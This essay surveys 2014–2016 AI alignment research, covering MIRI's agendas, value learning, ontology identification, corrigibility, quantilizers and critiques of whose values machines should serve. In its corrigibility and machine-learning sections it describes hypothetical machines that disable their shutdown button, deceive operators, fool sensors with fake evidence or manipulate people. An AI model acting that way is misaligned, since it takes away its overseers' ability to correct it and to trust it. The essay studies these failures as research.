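The result answers the complaint that assistance games work only on toy problems, at least for a task where everyone can see whether the house is finished. It doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the researchers chose how to model the builders. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) concerns another limit on what a robot can learn from people's actions, which applies even if they never make mistakes. Suppose a woman is equally likely to want tea or to want any hot drink. She must boil the kettle for tea, but if any hot drink will do, the kettle and the coffee machine are equally good. When she boils the kettle, the probability that she wants tea rises from a half to at most two-thirds, however rational the robot assumes she is. The robot can become more confident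 if she can do something that only someone who wants tea would do, and if it understands why she did it.

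## How did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agendas pose the problem?

While the Berkeley researchers adapted an existing tool, inverse reinforcement learning, MIRI's researchers started with a hypothetical machine smarter than people in nearly every field and asked what its builders would need to understand before making it. They addressed this question in two research agendas, as well as a report on value learning and a paper on machines that accept correction.

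### What the 2014 agenda meant by "aligned"

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". A machine can fail to do this by having a harmful goal, or by pursuing a good goal badly in a situation its programmers didn't foresee. Soares and Fallenstein also expected early versions to contain mistakes, so they wanted the machine to cooperate while its programmers corrected it. Following Omohundro, they expected that such a machine would by default have reason to acquire the resources people use and to deceive anyone who might stop it.

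They chose six research topics, four of which concern how a machine reasons.

| Challenge | Topic | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable pursuit of goals | Realistic world-models | How should a machine learn about a world that contains the machine itself? |
| Reliable pursuit of goals | Decision theory | What would happen if the machine did something that it will not in fact do? |
| Reliable pursuit of goals | Logical uncertainty | How confident should it be in a mathematical claim that it has no time to prove? |
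| Reliable pursuit of goals | Vingean reflection | How can it trust a successor that is smarter than itself? |
| Tolerance of error | Corrigibility | What kind of reasoning makes a machine accept correction? |
| Beneficial goals | Value learning | How can it learn what its operators want? |

Soares and Fallenstein thought that a machine with a good goal could still reason badly, and decision theory provides an example. Suppose two copies of one program must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A program that treats the other's move as fixed will calculate that defecting always gets it more, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But the copies run the same program and so make the same move, which means both defect and get 1 when they could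 have got 3. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory that avoids this mistake, because real machines will also deal with others who can partly predict what they will do.

"Vingean reflection", named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, concerns a machine that designs a successor smarter than itself. If the machine could work out everything the successor would do, the successor would be no smarter, so the machine must check it some other way. It could argue that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. But logicians found in the 1930s that a powerful formal system that proves its own reasoning sound is inconsistent.

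### Why reasoning came before values

Soares and Fallenstein defended this emphasis with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No program searches the whole tree, but programmers know from Shannon's description what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence, so that engineers could say why a shortcut should keep working outside the laboratory.

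They did not think testing could replace such an account. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant.

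Soares and Fallenstein also chose topics according to which problems could wait. A machine with poor vision has a reason to improve it, whatever its goal, so people could leave some of that work to the machine. They could not safely leave corrigibility to a machine that already had reasons to deceive them. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out because many researchers were already working on it.

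Soares and Fallenstein accepted that research on decision theory and logical uncertainty might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, including misaligned ones. But they argued that people probably could not build an aligned superintelligence without this theory, whereas poorly understood methods might be enough to build a misaligned one.

Later developments support the first half of this reply. Companies have built very capable systems with machine-learning methods that nobody fully understands, and without a solution to the problems in the table. The second half is still disputed, and the chess example supports it only weakly. Shannon had exact rules and a definition of checkmate, but nobody has shown that good reasoning in general has an equally exact definition for engineers to approximate.

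### The retitled agenda

MIRI later issued a revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), under the same report number. It kept the six topics and the definition of "aligned", but changed the heading "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification". The section still covers how a machine can learn its operators' preferences, under the name "the value learning problem". The new heading is broader, since a designer might specify values without having a machine learn them. It also fits MIRI's worry that readers would mistake value learning for the whole of alignment, though Soares and Fallenstein did not give a reason for the change.

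Other changes made the claims more modest. Soares and Fallenstein had originally written that in safety-critical applications it was crucial "that the theory come first". In the revision, "certain theoretical insights" were crucial instead. They also changed their claim that theory would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design to "markedly easier", and acknowledged that a more intuitive list of problems might give more weight to constraining AI or to value learning. They moved their reasons for choosing the topics from the end to the beginning and added a footnote saying that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human interests".

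### Why understanding what people want is not enough

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) begins with a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer. The system might steal resources, kidnap test subjects, or cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories, because nothing in the task rules these out. MIRI announced the paper, the last of six supporting its agenda, on 29 January 2015 (*New report*, 2015). The research priorities of 23 January had already cited it, presumably from a draft.

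Soares argued that a machine might know what people wanted without caring about it, even if, as many people point out, a machine clever enough to cure cancer would be clever enough to know that. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong, because understanding the process that shaped their goals doesn't replace those goals with reproduction. So a designer has to build a machine that both understands people's intentions and acts on them.

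The argument shows that an agent can understand a goal without being motivated to pursue it, but not how often this will happen in machines that people build. Unlike evolution, engineers can try to explain what they intend and correct their mistakes in conversation.

### Smiling machines

The best-known example in the report comes from Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 to train a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent machine to produce as much happiness as possible. Soares answered that the machine would mostly build cheap animatronic figures that the recogniser would classify as happy. Hibbard conceded the flaw in 2012.

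Suppose the machine has a tonne of material and the recogniser counts happy-looking things. The machine could provide for about 14 people of 70 kilograms each, or make 100,000 smiling figures of 10 grams each, which would score about 7,000 times as high. The score depends only on the number of faces, not on their size or whether they belong to something with a mind, so the machine will make the figures as small and mindless as it needs to. Soares quoted Russell's remark about neglected variables at this point, and the dam example showed the same effect with water.

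Programmers could forbid animatronics, but the machine might then drug people. If they forbade drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Soares objected to such patches even if the programmers could find no more loopholes, because the machine would still be searching for one.

He suggested learning as a way out. Nobody can write a good rule for recognising a cat in a video, but people can train a program on examples. They could likewise show a machine outcomes with labels such as "good" and "bad", and let it work out the rule. But this approach can still lead to the smiling figures, even when the labels are correct. Suppose every happy person in the training set is labelled "good" and every case of pointless suffering is labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that look happy are good. A smiling doll labelled "worthless" would rule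 this out, but nobody thought to include one because the point is too obvious to a person.

### Ambiguities, diamonds and friends in hiding

Soares wanted a machine that would notice the missing doll and ask about it. He called this ambiguity identification, and illustrated it with an old parable, which may not be true, about a program that learned to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. It did very well on photographs that its makers had held back for testing, because those had the same flaw, but it failed on new ones. MIRI's 2016 agenda retells the story with Soviet and American tanks, citing the same 1992 source.

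It is hard for a machine to choose useful questions to ask its programmers, because a training set leaves almost everything open. Soares imagined a machine that spends its first week asking whether wind patterns matter and its second asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether the happy-looking things need brains, its programmers have lost interest. To ask useful questions, the machine must already know something about which differences people are likely to care about, which is part of what it was supposed to learn.

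Ontology identification concerns what happens to a machine's goal when its model of the world changes. An ontology, in this sense, is the list of basic things that a model contains. Soares used the goal of making diamond, which is far simpler than human happiness. Programmers who think in terms of atoms train the machine to value carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the machine discovers nuclear physics, its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the program that counts diamond by looking for atoms finds none.

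Suppose the machine is 99.9 per cent sure of the new physics. An ordinary furnace would make a kilogram of diamond whichever theory is true. Some absurd procedure would make 100 kilograms if the old theory were true, and nothing otherwise. The counting program scores every outcome under the new physics as zero. The furnace therefore gets an expected score of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, the absurd procedure gets 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the machine chooses the absurd procedure. The machine still has the same goal, but it now chooses actions only by their results under a theory that is almost certainly false.

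A person would say that everyone had always meant a nucleus with six protons when they talked about carbon. Soares wanted a machine to draw the same conclusion, perhaps by working out again what the labels in its original examples referred to. He thought this would need models with several levels, since people rarely think of a friend or a chair as a collection of atoms.

These difficulties led him to consider a machine that models its operators and acts on what they want, an approach he called "do what I mean". He counted inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one version and illustrated its limits with an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or abandon him somewhere dangerous and use the money this saves to benefit the operator. Either way, it reports "your friend is safe". If the operator believes the report, she sees a better outcome when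 the friend is abandoned, although she would be horrified if she knew. A machine that treats her preferences as preferences about what she observes will abandon him.

Soares wrote that existing versions of IRL defined preferences in terms of observations. That doesn't quite match Ng and Russell's version, in which the reward function assigns numbers to states of the world. But the person in their model always sees which state she is in, so the model can't represent a friend whose fate is hidden from her. The example is fair when IRL is applied to real people, because they can be deceived.

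The machine might also change the operator to make her easier to please. Designers can't just forbid it to influence her, because every question it asks influences her. The diamond problem also applies to the operator, because the machine has to keep track of which part of its model represents her as its picture of her develops from a simple set of rewards into a body made of cells and atoms.

MIRI's view of IRL was therefore mixed. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called such techniques "a good start" but added that many questions remained unanswered. Soares also thought further work on them might be a good start. In the 2016 agenda, MIRI researchers were blunter. They doubted that IRL would scale safely, because it assumes that people are pursuing a reward function when they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral", though they credited Owain Evans and his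 colleagues with beginning to address this.

Kaj Sotala, a MIRI research associate, questioned whether preferences were the right thing to extract. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) summarises his argument that the standard concept of preference is insufficient as a definition of human values. He objected, among other things, that it handles inner conflict badly, as when an addict has a desire he wishes he didn't have. Drawing on research on emotion and moral psychology, Sotala proposed defining values as mental representations connected with how the brain evaluates things.

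Even a perfect model of what operators intend doesn't settle cases where they don't know what they intend. For these cases, Soares considered having the machine predict what the operators would decide after hearing more moral arguments, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. Here the meaning of "values" shifts from preferences towards the word's everyday moral sense. Soares saw a danger in the search for arguments. Among ordinary people, an argument that persuades careful sceptics is often a good one, but a superintelligent search for the most persuasive argument might find one that causes a religious conversion or a psychotic breakdown. Asking a person to judge whether the argument is valid doesn't help, because she has to hear it first.

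### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Omohundro's argument that a machine will guard its goal also applies to one that is still learning its values. Soares pointed out that a machine that already values smiling figures, and predicts that more training will lower the score it gives them, might remove the part of itself that learns. Armstrong described the same difficulty by comparing values with facts. He said a machine's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and may lead it to steer the learning. He thought the problem had a full solution for machines that work with probabilities over utility functions, but acknowledged that this might be too restrictive.

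Corrigible machines are not supposed to resist correction. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein described them as agents that reason as if they are incomplete and "potentially flawed in dangerous ways". They rejected some easy solutions. A machine that is uncertain about morality will learn from people, but it will still protect its way of handling uncertainty, even if that is faulty. Penalizing deception gives the machine a reason to find forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

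*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, listed what a corrigible machine should do. It should at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures or tell someone about them, and ensure that any new machines it builds are open to correction. The paper then concentrated on one small part of this, the shutdown problem, which is how to write a utility function for a machine with an off button so that it shuts down when somebody presses the button but neither prevents nor causes the pressing.

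The obvious design for a shutdown button, which switches the machine from one utility function for normal work to another for shutting down, can give the machine a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, shutting down is worth 1, and there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will press the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, while disabling it is worth 10, so the machine disables it. If shutting down is worth 100 instead, the machine does best by pressing the button itself.

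| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 37 | 10 | 100 |
| 1, plus a correction of 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last row shows a method that Armstrong had devised, called utility indifference. It adds a correction θ to the shutdown case, which makes up the difference between what the machine expects from its plan if nobody presses the button and what it expects if somebody does:

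$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+\theta & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

$$\theta = \mathbb E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

*U*ₙ is the utility of normal work and *U*ₛ is the utility of shutting down. The machine now gains nothing by touching the button, and if somebody presses it, the machine's best option is to shut down.

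The indifference correction makes the machine plan as if nobody will ever stop it. Suppose a careful plan scores 10 and a hasty one scores 11, but the hasty plan leaves the gas on if somebody stops the machine halfway. The correction compensates the machine for the bad shutdown, so the hasty plan scores 11 however likely the button is to be pressed. The machine also has no reason to keep the button working. It would leave a loose wire alone if repairing it lowered its score by 0.1, and it might build helpers that ignore the button. Soares and his co-authors regarded the shutdown problem as still open, and the agenda called indifference a partial solution.

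In the Berkeley off-switch game, the machine defers because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. MIRI's researchers instead wanted a machine that would accept shutdown even if it was mistakenly certain of its goal. That would be a better safeguard, but nobody at MIRI had a utility function that provided it.

### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

MIRI announced in its *May 2016 Newsletter* that half of its team would work on systems inspired by neural networks. Jessica Taylor led the new programme. Her talk, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, lists the programme's assumptions: that advanced AI will probably resemble more powerful versions of existing machine learning, that it may arrive within a couple of decades, and that people should build it to carry out limited tasks. She was not sure of any of these but thought them plausible enough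 to work on.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight areas of research.

| Area | What the researchers wanted |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A system that notices when its training examples don't settle a case, and asks |
| Robust human imitation | A system that reliably does what a trusted person would have done on a difficult task |
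| Informed oversight | Actions that a human overseer can judge, for instance a novel that comes with a list of the books it copies |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Goals about the world itself, and not about the machine's sensors |
| Conservative concepts | An ordinary screwdriver, when someone asks for a screwdriver, instead of a microscopic one |
| Impact measures | A new house built without stripping the neighbours' houses for materials |
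| Mild optimization | A system that stops when it has done the job well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no default reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources |

Inductive ambiguity identification is a version of the tank problem that has some mathematical theory. In "Knows What It Knows" learning, a program keeps a set of candidate rules and answers only when they all give the same answer. Otherwise it asks a person. Suppose it starts with 1,000 rules, one of which is right, and the person never mislabels anything. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the program asks at most 999 questions and never gives a wrong answer. In the tank example, the program asks about a bright photograph of an American tank because the rules "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness" give it different labels.

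This guarantee fails if the right rule is not in the set, since the remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer. Carey's objection to the off-switch game depends on the same gap. In her talk, Taylor described an attempt to weaken the assumption. The program has a probability distribution *Q* over rules, the true distribution is *P*, and for every rule *f*

$$Q(f) \ge \tfrac{1}{k}\,P(f)$$

With *k* = 100, the program must assign a probability of at least 0.1 per cent to a rule whose true probability is 10 per cent. The program may badly misjudge the odds, but it cannot rule out the correct rule. Taylor reported promising early results in some settings and said the work was unfinished.

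The second half of Dewey's old problem, how to write a goal about the world, appears in the fourth area. Taylor and colleagues imagined a robot that should put a sandwich in a room. A camera, a scale and a person with a button all report on its success. The robot could make a sandwich. It could also put a photograph of one in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button. They proposed to start from a state *G* in which there certainly is a sandwich, and to score every other state *S* by how similar it is:

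$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S)-\phi(G)\rVert^2$$

Here φ reduces a detailed description of the world to a few features. If the robot chooses features that help it predict what it would see later, the photograph and the sandwich will have different features, because moving the camera would show that the photograph is only a photograph.

A robot can defeat this by plugging its sensors into a virtual world, where a virtual sandwich will always look right from every angle. The researchers suggested requiring the features to change slowly. Just before the robot connects itself, it can still look round and see that there is no sandwich, so that moment is far from the real sandwich in feature terms, say 10 units. If the features can move by at most 1 unit per step, the virtual sandwich must be at least 9 units from the real one, so it scores badly. Taylor and colleagues thought this idea worth exploring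 but had not formalised it, and a robot that entered the virtual world over many small steps might still get round it.

So many of these examples involve a machine trying too hard, and mild optimization is a response to this. Bostrom had suggested a machine that accepts any plan that is good enough. But if someone asks it for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent certainty, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the request. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks possible actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent.

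Suppose one action in a million from a normally safe source is catastrophic. Even if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1 per cent, they make up only one in 10,000 of that group, whereas a machine that always took the best-ranked action might choose a catastrophic one every time. The same arithmetic limits what the quantilizer can do. If only one action in a million would cure cancer, it will find a cure at most once in 10,000 attempts. Its designer therefore needs a source of actions that is safe and already contains a fair number of solutions, and for hard tasks nobody knows where to get one.

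Taylor and colleagues wanted these systems to be "aligned with the interests of the operators", whereas the 2014 agenda had spoken of "human interests". This changed little in the technical parts, since Soares had already defined value learning as learning the operators' preferences, but it mattered more for the programme's goal. Taylor's talk contrasted a machine that cures cancer or builds a million houses with one that learns human values and does what people would approve of after reflection. She hoped the more limited machine would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which researchers could work on the ambitious version with less time pressure. This would also let them postpone the question of whose values the ambitious version should ultimately serve.

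### Assessments, and what became of the programme

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its staff, technical advisers and outside experts review several of MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on the agent foundations agenda and that it wasn't clear the agenda had much potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI. It recommended a grant of $500,000 despite what it called strong reservations. The same year it recommended more than ten times as much for Russell's centre at Berkeley, though over five years.

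MIRI had already answered the doubt about relevance by arguing in its agenda that theory has to come before trustworthy shortcuts. Taylor gave a more modest defence in her talk, saying that research from several points of view made it less likely that everyone would overlook something important. The best reply to the doubt about progress was *Logical Induction* (2016), in which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. If the probabilities were prices, no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, citing a very favourable review of this work by an outside machine-learning researcher.

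The result answered a question from the 2014 table but left open whether those were the right questions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* thought MIRI's method was to start on the whole problem by finding a subproblem that any solution would have to address. The commenter doubted that this worked for ontology identification, because solving the diamond problem would not help much with inferring what people want, while any method that could infer this would probably solve the diamond problem along the way.

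Later researchers took the problem more seriously. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, wanted a way to make a prediction model report what it knows when it predicts a future that looks good but is bad. In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the researchers tried a series of training strategies and found that they failed on ontology identification. The model might not think in terms that match the human question. Soares's diamond machine faced the same problem, though ARC was concerned with a model's knowledge and Soares with its goal.

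MIRI itself made little progress on values. In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that no one knew a simple rule for deriving people's true values from observations of them, or even for deriving a good goal for a machine with a limited task. Taylor and her co-author Patrick LaVictoire left MIRI that year, and the institute did little further work on the machine-learning agenda. In 2018 it began keeping most of its new research private by default, and in 2020 it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By 2024 it had turned mainly to policy and public communication.

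*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's web page for the 2014 agenda, described the institute's mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human machine intelligence has a positive impact. MIRI's website has since carried the line "Do Not Accept the creation of superintelligence."

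## Whose values did the agendas of 2014 to 2016 have in mind?

MIRI's researchers hoped that a limited machine would give people time to decide whom a more ambitious one should serve. The other agendas also left that decision open, mostly without comment. The people they mentioned ranged from everyone alive to whoever is operating the machine.

| Document | Whose values or wishes |
|---|---|
| Russell's Edge comment (2014) | "the values of the human race" |
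| MIRI's agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | "the preferences of its operators" |
| The open letter (January 2015) | "what we want them to do" |
| *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) | "our own values and preferences" |
| The Berkeley cooperative game (June 2016) | One human, playing with one robot |
| MIRI's machine-learning agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016) | "the interests of the operators" |

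The operators might be ten engineers at one company, and "we" in the open letter could mean the signatories, the public or whoever buys the system.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a machine should learn its operators' preferences, then added in a footnote, "Or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures, etc." They granted that there are many philosophical concerns about which goals would be ethical for a superintelligent system, but held that a solution to value learning is important "regardless". A page later they warned that operators with total control of such a system would create a moral hazard "of extraordinary proportions", because a few people would hold unprecedented power. (A moral hazard is a situation in which people can take risks at others' expense.) They wanted designers to consider machines that act in the interest of all humanity, or perhaps all sentient life, as well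 as on their operators' intentions, but they did not pursue the philosophical questions further.

In his San Juan slides, Russell weighed difficulties, including disagreement between people, against the vast record of human behaviour. That record can help a machine work out what each person wants, but it cannot settle their disagreements. For example, a complete record of what a vegetarian and a butcher want would only show more exactly how they differ.

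Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discussed ethics mostly in the short-term section of their research priorities. They asked how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage. They also asked how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should engage the public on such trade-offs, and whether the trade-offs should be the subject of national standards. They did not return to the question of who decides when they discussed long-term systems, which would affect far more people than cars.

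### The argument for postponing the question

The footnote's "regardless" implies that, whoever a machine ought to serve, somebody has to know how to make it take on a goal. If nobody does, a machine meant for all humanity and one meant for its owner will both fail. Filling the biosphere with smiling figures, for example, would benefit neither humanity nor the owner. Research on making machines take on goals therefore helps whatever philosophers conclude about whom machines should serve.

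Part of the alignment problem does not depend on whose values a machine is given. The definition of diamond is not morally contested, yet Soares could not say how to keep a machine aimed at making diamond once its model of physics changed. The shutdown problem is similar, since people need to be able to stop a machine with a bad goal no matter who chose the goal.

A method that could install any goal could also install a dictator's. If researchers learn how to install goals before anyone has settled whose goals to install, the owners of the first working machine will decide, and the easiest choice will be their own. Soares and Fallenstein described this moral hazard, and their own programme would bring it closer if it succeeded. This isn't a reason to stop the research, because an uncontrolled machine could be worse. But the question of whose goals to install has to be settled before the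 first such machine works, and the agendas had no plan for settling it by then.

The argument also assumes that researchers could recognise success without first choosing whose values count. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, noted that Dewey's value learner has no criterion for a correct utility function. Suppose a learner recommends closing a street to cars, and the residents approve while the shopkeepers don't. An engineer checking whether it has learned "human values" must decide whom to ask. Soares avoided this problem by defining the task as acting "as its operators intended", which chooses the operators and makes their intentions the test.

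### What learning from behaviour already decides

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell favoured and the research priorities suggested, is less neutral than a general ability to install goals, because it can only take account of those whose behaviour the machine observes. That could include animals, whose learning the method's inventors had hoped to model. It leaves out people who haven't been born, and it would have much less evidence about someone who rarely goes online than about someone who posts every day.

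Behaviour also shows what people choose without showing why. Imagine two residents who vote against installing a lift. One can't afford it, and the other wants to keep out a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. If both feel equally strongly, a learner that extracts only the strength of their preferences will give their votes equal weight. Many people would discount the spiteful vote, or say that the neighbour has a right to reach her flat however the vote goes. A designer could add either rule, but it would come from a moral view, not from the residents' behaviour.

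Russell's partial answer was that machines should learn from people's attitudes to behaviour as well as from the behaviour itself. If the other residents are disgusted by the spiteful vote, their disgust is evidence too. But this works only for conduct that the surrounding society already condemns. A machine that learned from the record of a slave-owning society would have found plenty of approval for slavery.

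### Norms that a reward function misses

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), computer scientists at Tufts University, argued that behaviour is a poor guide to ethics even when the people being watched behave well. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* replied directly to the research priorities. It argued that people judge an action by the agent's intentions, its reasons, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Its example is someone opening a fire hydrant. She may be putting out a fire or cooling down children in a heatwave, and in a drought she may be breaking emergency water restrictions. A camera records only that she turned a valve. Conversely, one bystander may call a nurse for a person in pain while another holds his hand, though both follow the same norm.

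A machine that only reproduces what it saw can't explain its actions by citing a goal or a rule. Asked why it is standing in a queue, it could say that it learned to queue this way, but not that it is there to get a ticket or that this is how queues work. Arnold and colleagues thought people would need such explanations to correct a robot while it was acting.

They also described what happens when a machine learns from a bad example. A simulated shopper can buy or steal a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to it. The penalty for being caught stealing is 100. Ignoring a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30, and stealing is worth 60 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of being caught. Stealing is worth more than buying when *p* is below 30 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is worth 50. The shopper learns to steal, and a machine that learns from the shopper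 learns to steal too. Russell's robot would not want the trinket for itself, just as it does not want coffee, but it might help with the theft if it served only the shopper.

Arnold and colleagues' technical argument concerns norms that depend on the past. Suppose two children share a swing, and the rule is that whoever went last must wait. A robot hands out turns, and its model of the world has a single state for "the swing is free", regardless of who went last. In a Markov decision process, every reward function has a best policy that is fixed, meaning that it takes the same action every time it is in the same state. So no reward function can make taking turns better than every fixed policy. If the reward is the same for either child, the robot may alternate between them, but it may also give one child the swing all day. Their own example has three states and two norms, and any fixed policy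 breaks the norms half the time.

An engineer can repair the swing model by adding "who went last" to the state. Arnold and colleagues anticipated this repair and argued that, to cover every conceivable norm, the state would have to include the robot's whole history. The robot would then never be in the same state twice, so it could not generalise from what it had seen. The engineer could keep only the morally relevant parts of the history, but inverse reinforcement learning does not identify them.

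They proposed to store norms explicitly, as statements in logic, and let the robot seek reward only through actions that satisfy them as far as possible. In a grid of nine squares with two goals, a robot with a norm against entering the nearer goal learns to go to the other one. A robot might learn some norms from spoken instructions and others from examples of acceptable and unacceptable sequences of actions, so people would not have to write every norm by hand.

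The swing argument is correct, but it is a stronger objection to reward functions defined on simple states than to learning from people, because examples of acceptable sequences are also behaviour a system can learn from. The Berkeley game lets the human teach, which helps with explanations, but its reward function still depends on the current state, so it has the same trouble with turn-taking. The Tufts proposal did not settle whose norms the robot should store either. Arnold and colleagues wrote that the question of who trains a system arises in any attempt to teach machines ethics, and cited Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users quickly taught to sound like a Nazi. But they said their own critique was mainly about what ethical action is.

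Members of the group kept working on the subject. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compared inverse reinforcement learning with a system that infers norms. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argued that a robot also needs to understand a norm's purpose, and that learning from data alone is not enough for this.

### What a value is, if not a preference

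The objection from inside MIRI was about the word "preference". Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, pointed out that utility theory treats a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and gives out a choice. In one psychological test, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the *other* one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and receive the tray with two, although they understand the rule. A value learner that took their choices at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

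A black box also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala thought the change made sense because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. A machine that knew only that landowners preferred unlimited ownership, and not why, could not have worked this out.

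Sotala defined values as concepts that a person has come to care about for their own sake, because they group together situations that were rewarding in the past. The person's valuation of a concept takes the form of a good or bad feeling attached to it. For example, someone who has been assaulted on a street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there. A value learner would find out what a person experiences as rewarding, map the feelings attached to that person's concepts, and use the map to rank outcomes. Sotala called the definition preliminary and acknowledged that it was not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

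He wanted a model that would fit Western and non-Western people, and autistic and non-autistic ones, but he said his paper did not focus on how to combine their conflicting values. He thought a person with contradictory intuitions might reach different conclusions depending on which dilemma they considered first, so there might be no single correct end point. He suggested that the machine could then nudge people towards values that as many of them as possible could agree on, if their present values endorsed being nudged.

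This would produce agreement partly by changing the people who disagree. Soares had listed a similar danger, a machine that changes its operator to make her easier to please. The difference is that Sotala requires consent, which is a weak safeguard if each nudge changes the values that the machine will consult about the next one.

### "What gives scientists such as Russell the right?"

Slate's *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (April 2016) made a more political criticism, arguing that Russell had overlooked what social scientists learned from an earlier generation of AI. In 1990 the sociologist Harry Collins argued that communities know things they can't fully spell out, such as how to greet someone or when to vote. A robot that looks after old people in Japan behaves acceptably because its programmers understand Japanese society. On this view, a machine learns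 only the values of the community that built it, not human values in general. The article also cited psychologists' finding that experimental results from rich Western democracies often fail to hold elsewhere.

Russell told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that a machine could learn a good cross-section of human values from what people do and from the books and films they make. The Slate writer asked what a machine would learn about race in America from *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Donald Trump's supporters and Bernie Sanders's supporters would not agree on much either. The writer concluded that the harder problem is who ought to have the power to make AI obey their values, and asked what gave "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" the right to decide.

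Russell had already given a partial reply in his interview. He thought a machine might miss some "bits and pieces left in the corners" that people disagree about, but that it could not do much harm if it had the basics right. Where values conflict, he thought it should err on the side of doing nothing, which is sensible if doing nothing is harmless. But if one daughter wants the household robot to call a doctor for her father and another thinks he should be left in peace, doing nothing gives the second daughter what she wants.

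Russell answered at greater length in his 2019 book, which quotes the essay's question as the words of "one critic". In the passages that Gardels reprints, Russell says that he never proposed to install a single value system of his own design, and that "putting in values" is the mistake he wants to avoid. By "values" he meant preferences. A machine would learn a separate model of each person to predict which life that person would prefer, and would remain uncertain about its predictions. He thought billions of such models were feasible, since Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. He also wrote that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas the wrong way without catastrophe, because the survival of the human race is not a dilemma.

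This refutes the charge that Russell wanted to impose his own tastes, and he is right that people who disagree about abortion or taxes can agree about extinction. It doesn't answer the question about power, because a machine with a separate model of each person still needs a rule for acting when the models conflict. In a later exchange with Gardels, Russell gave the example of a simple utilitarian machine that adds up everyone's utilities. If an action affected only Chinese people, the machine would follow their preferences, and likewise for Americans. An action that affected both would require trade-offs, as it would if the United Nations or Microsoft made the choice.

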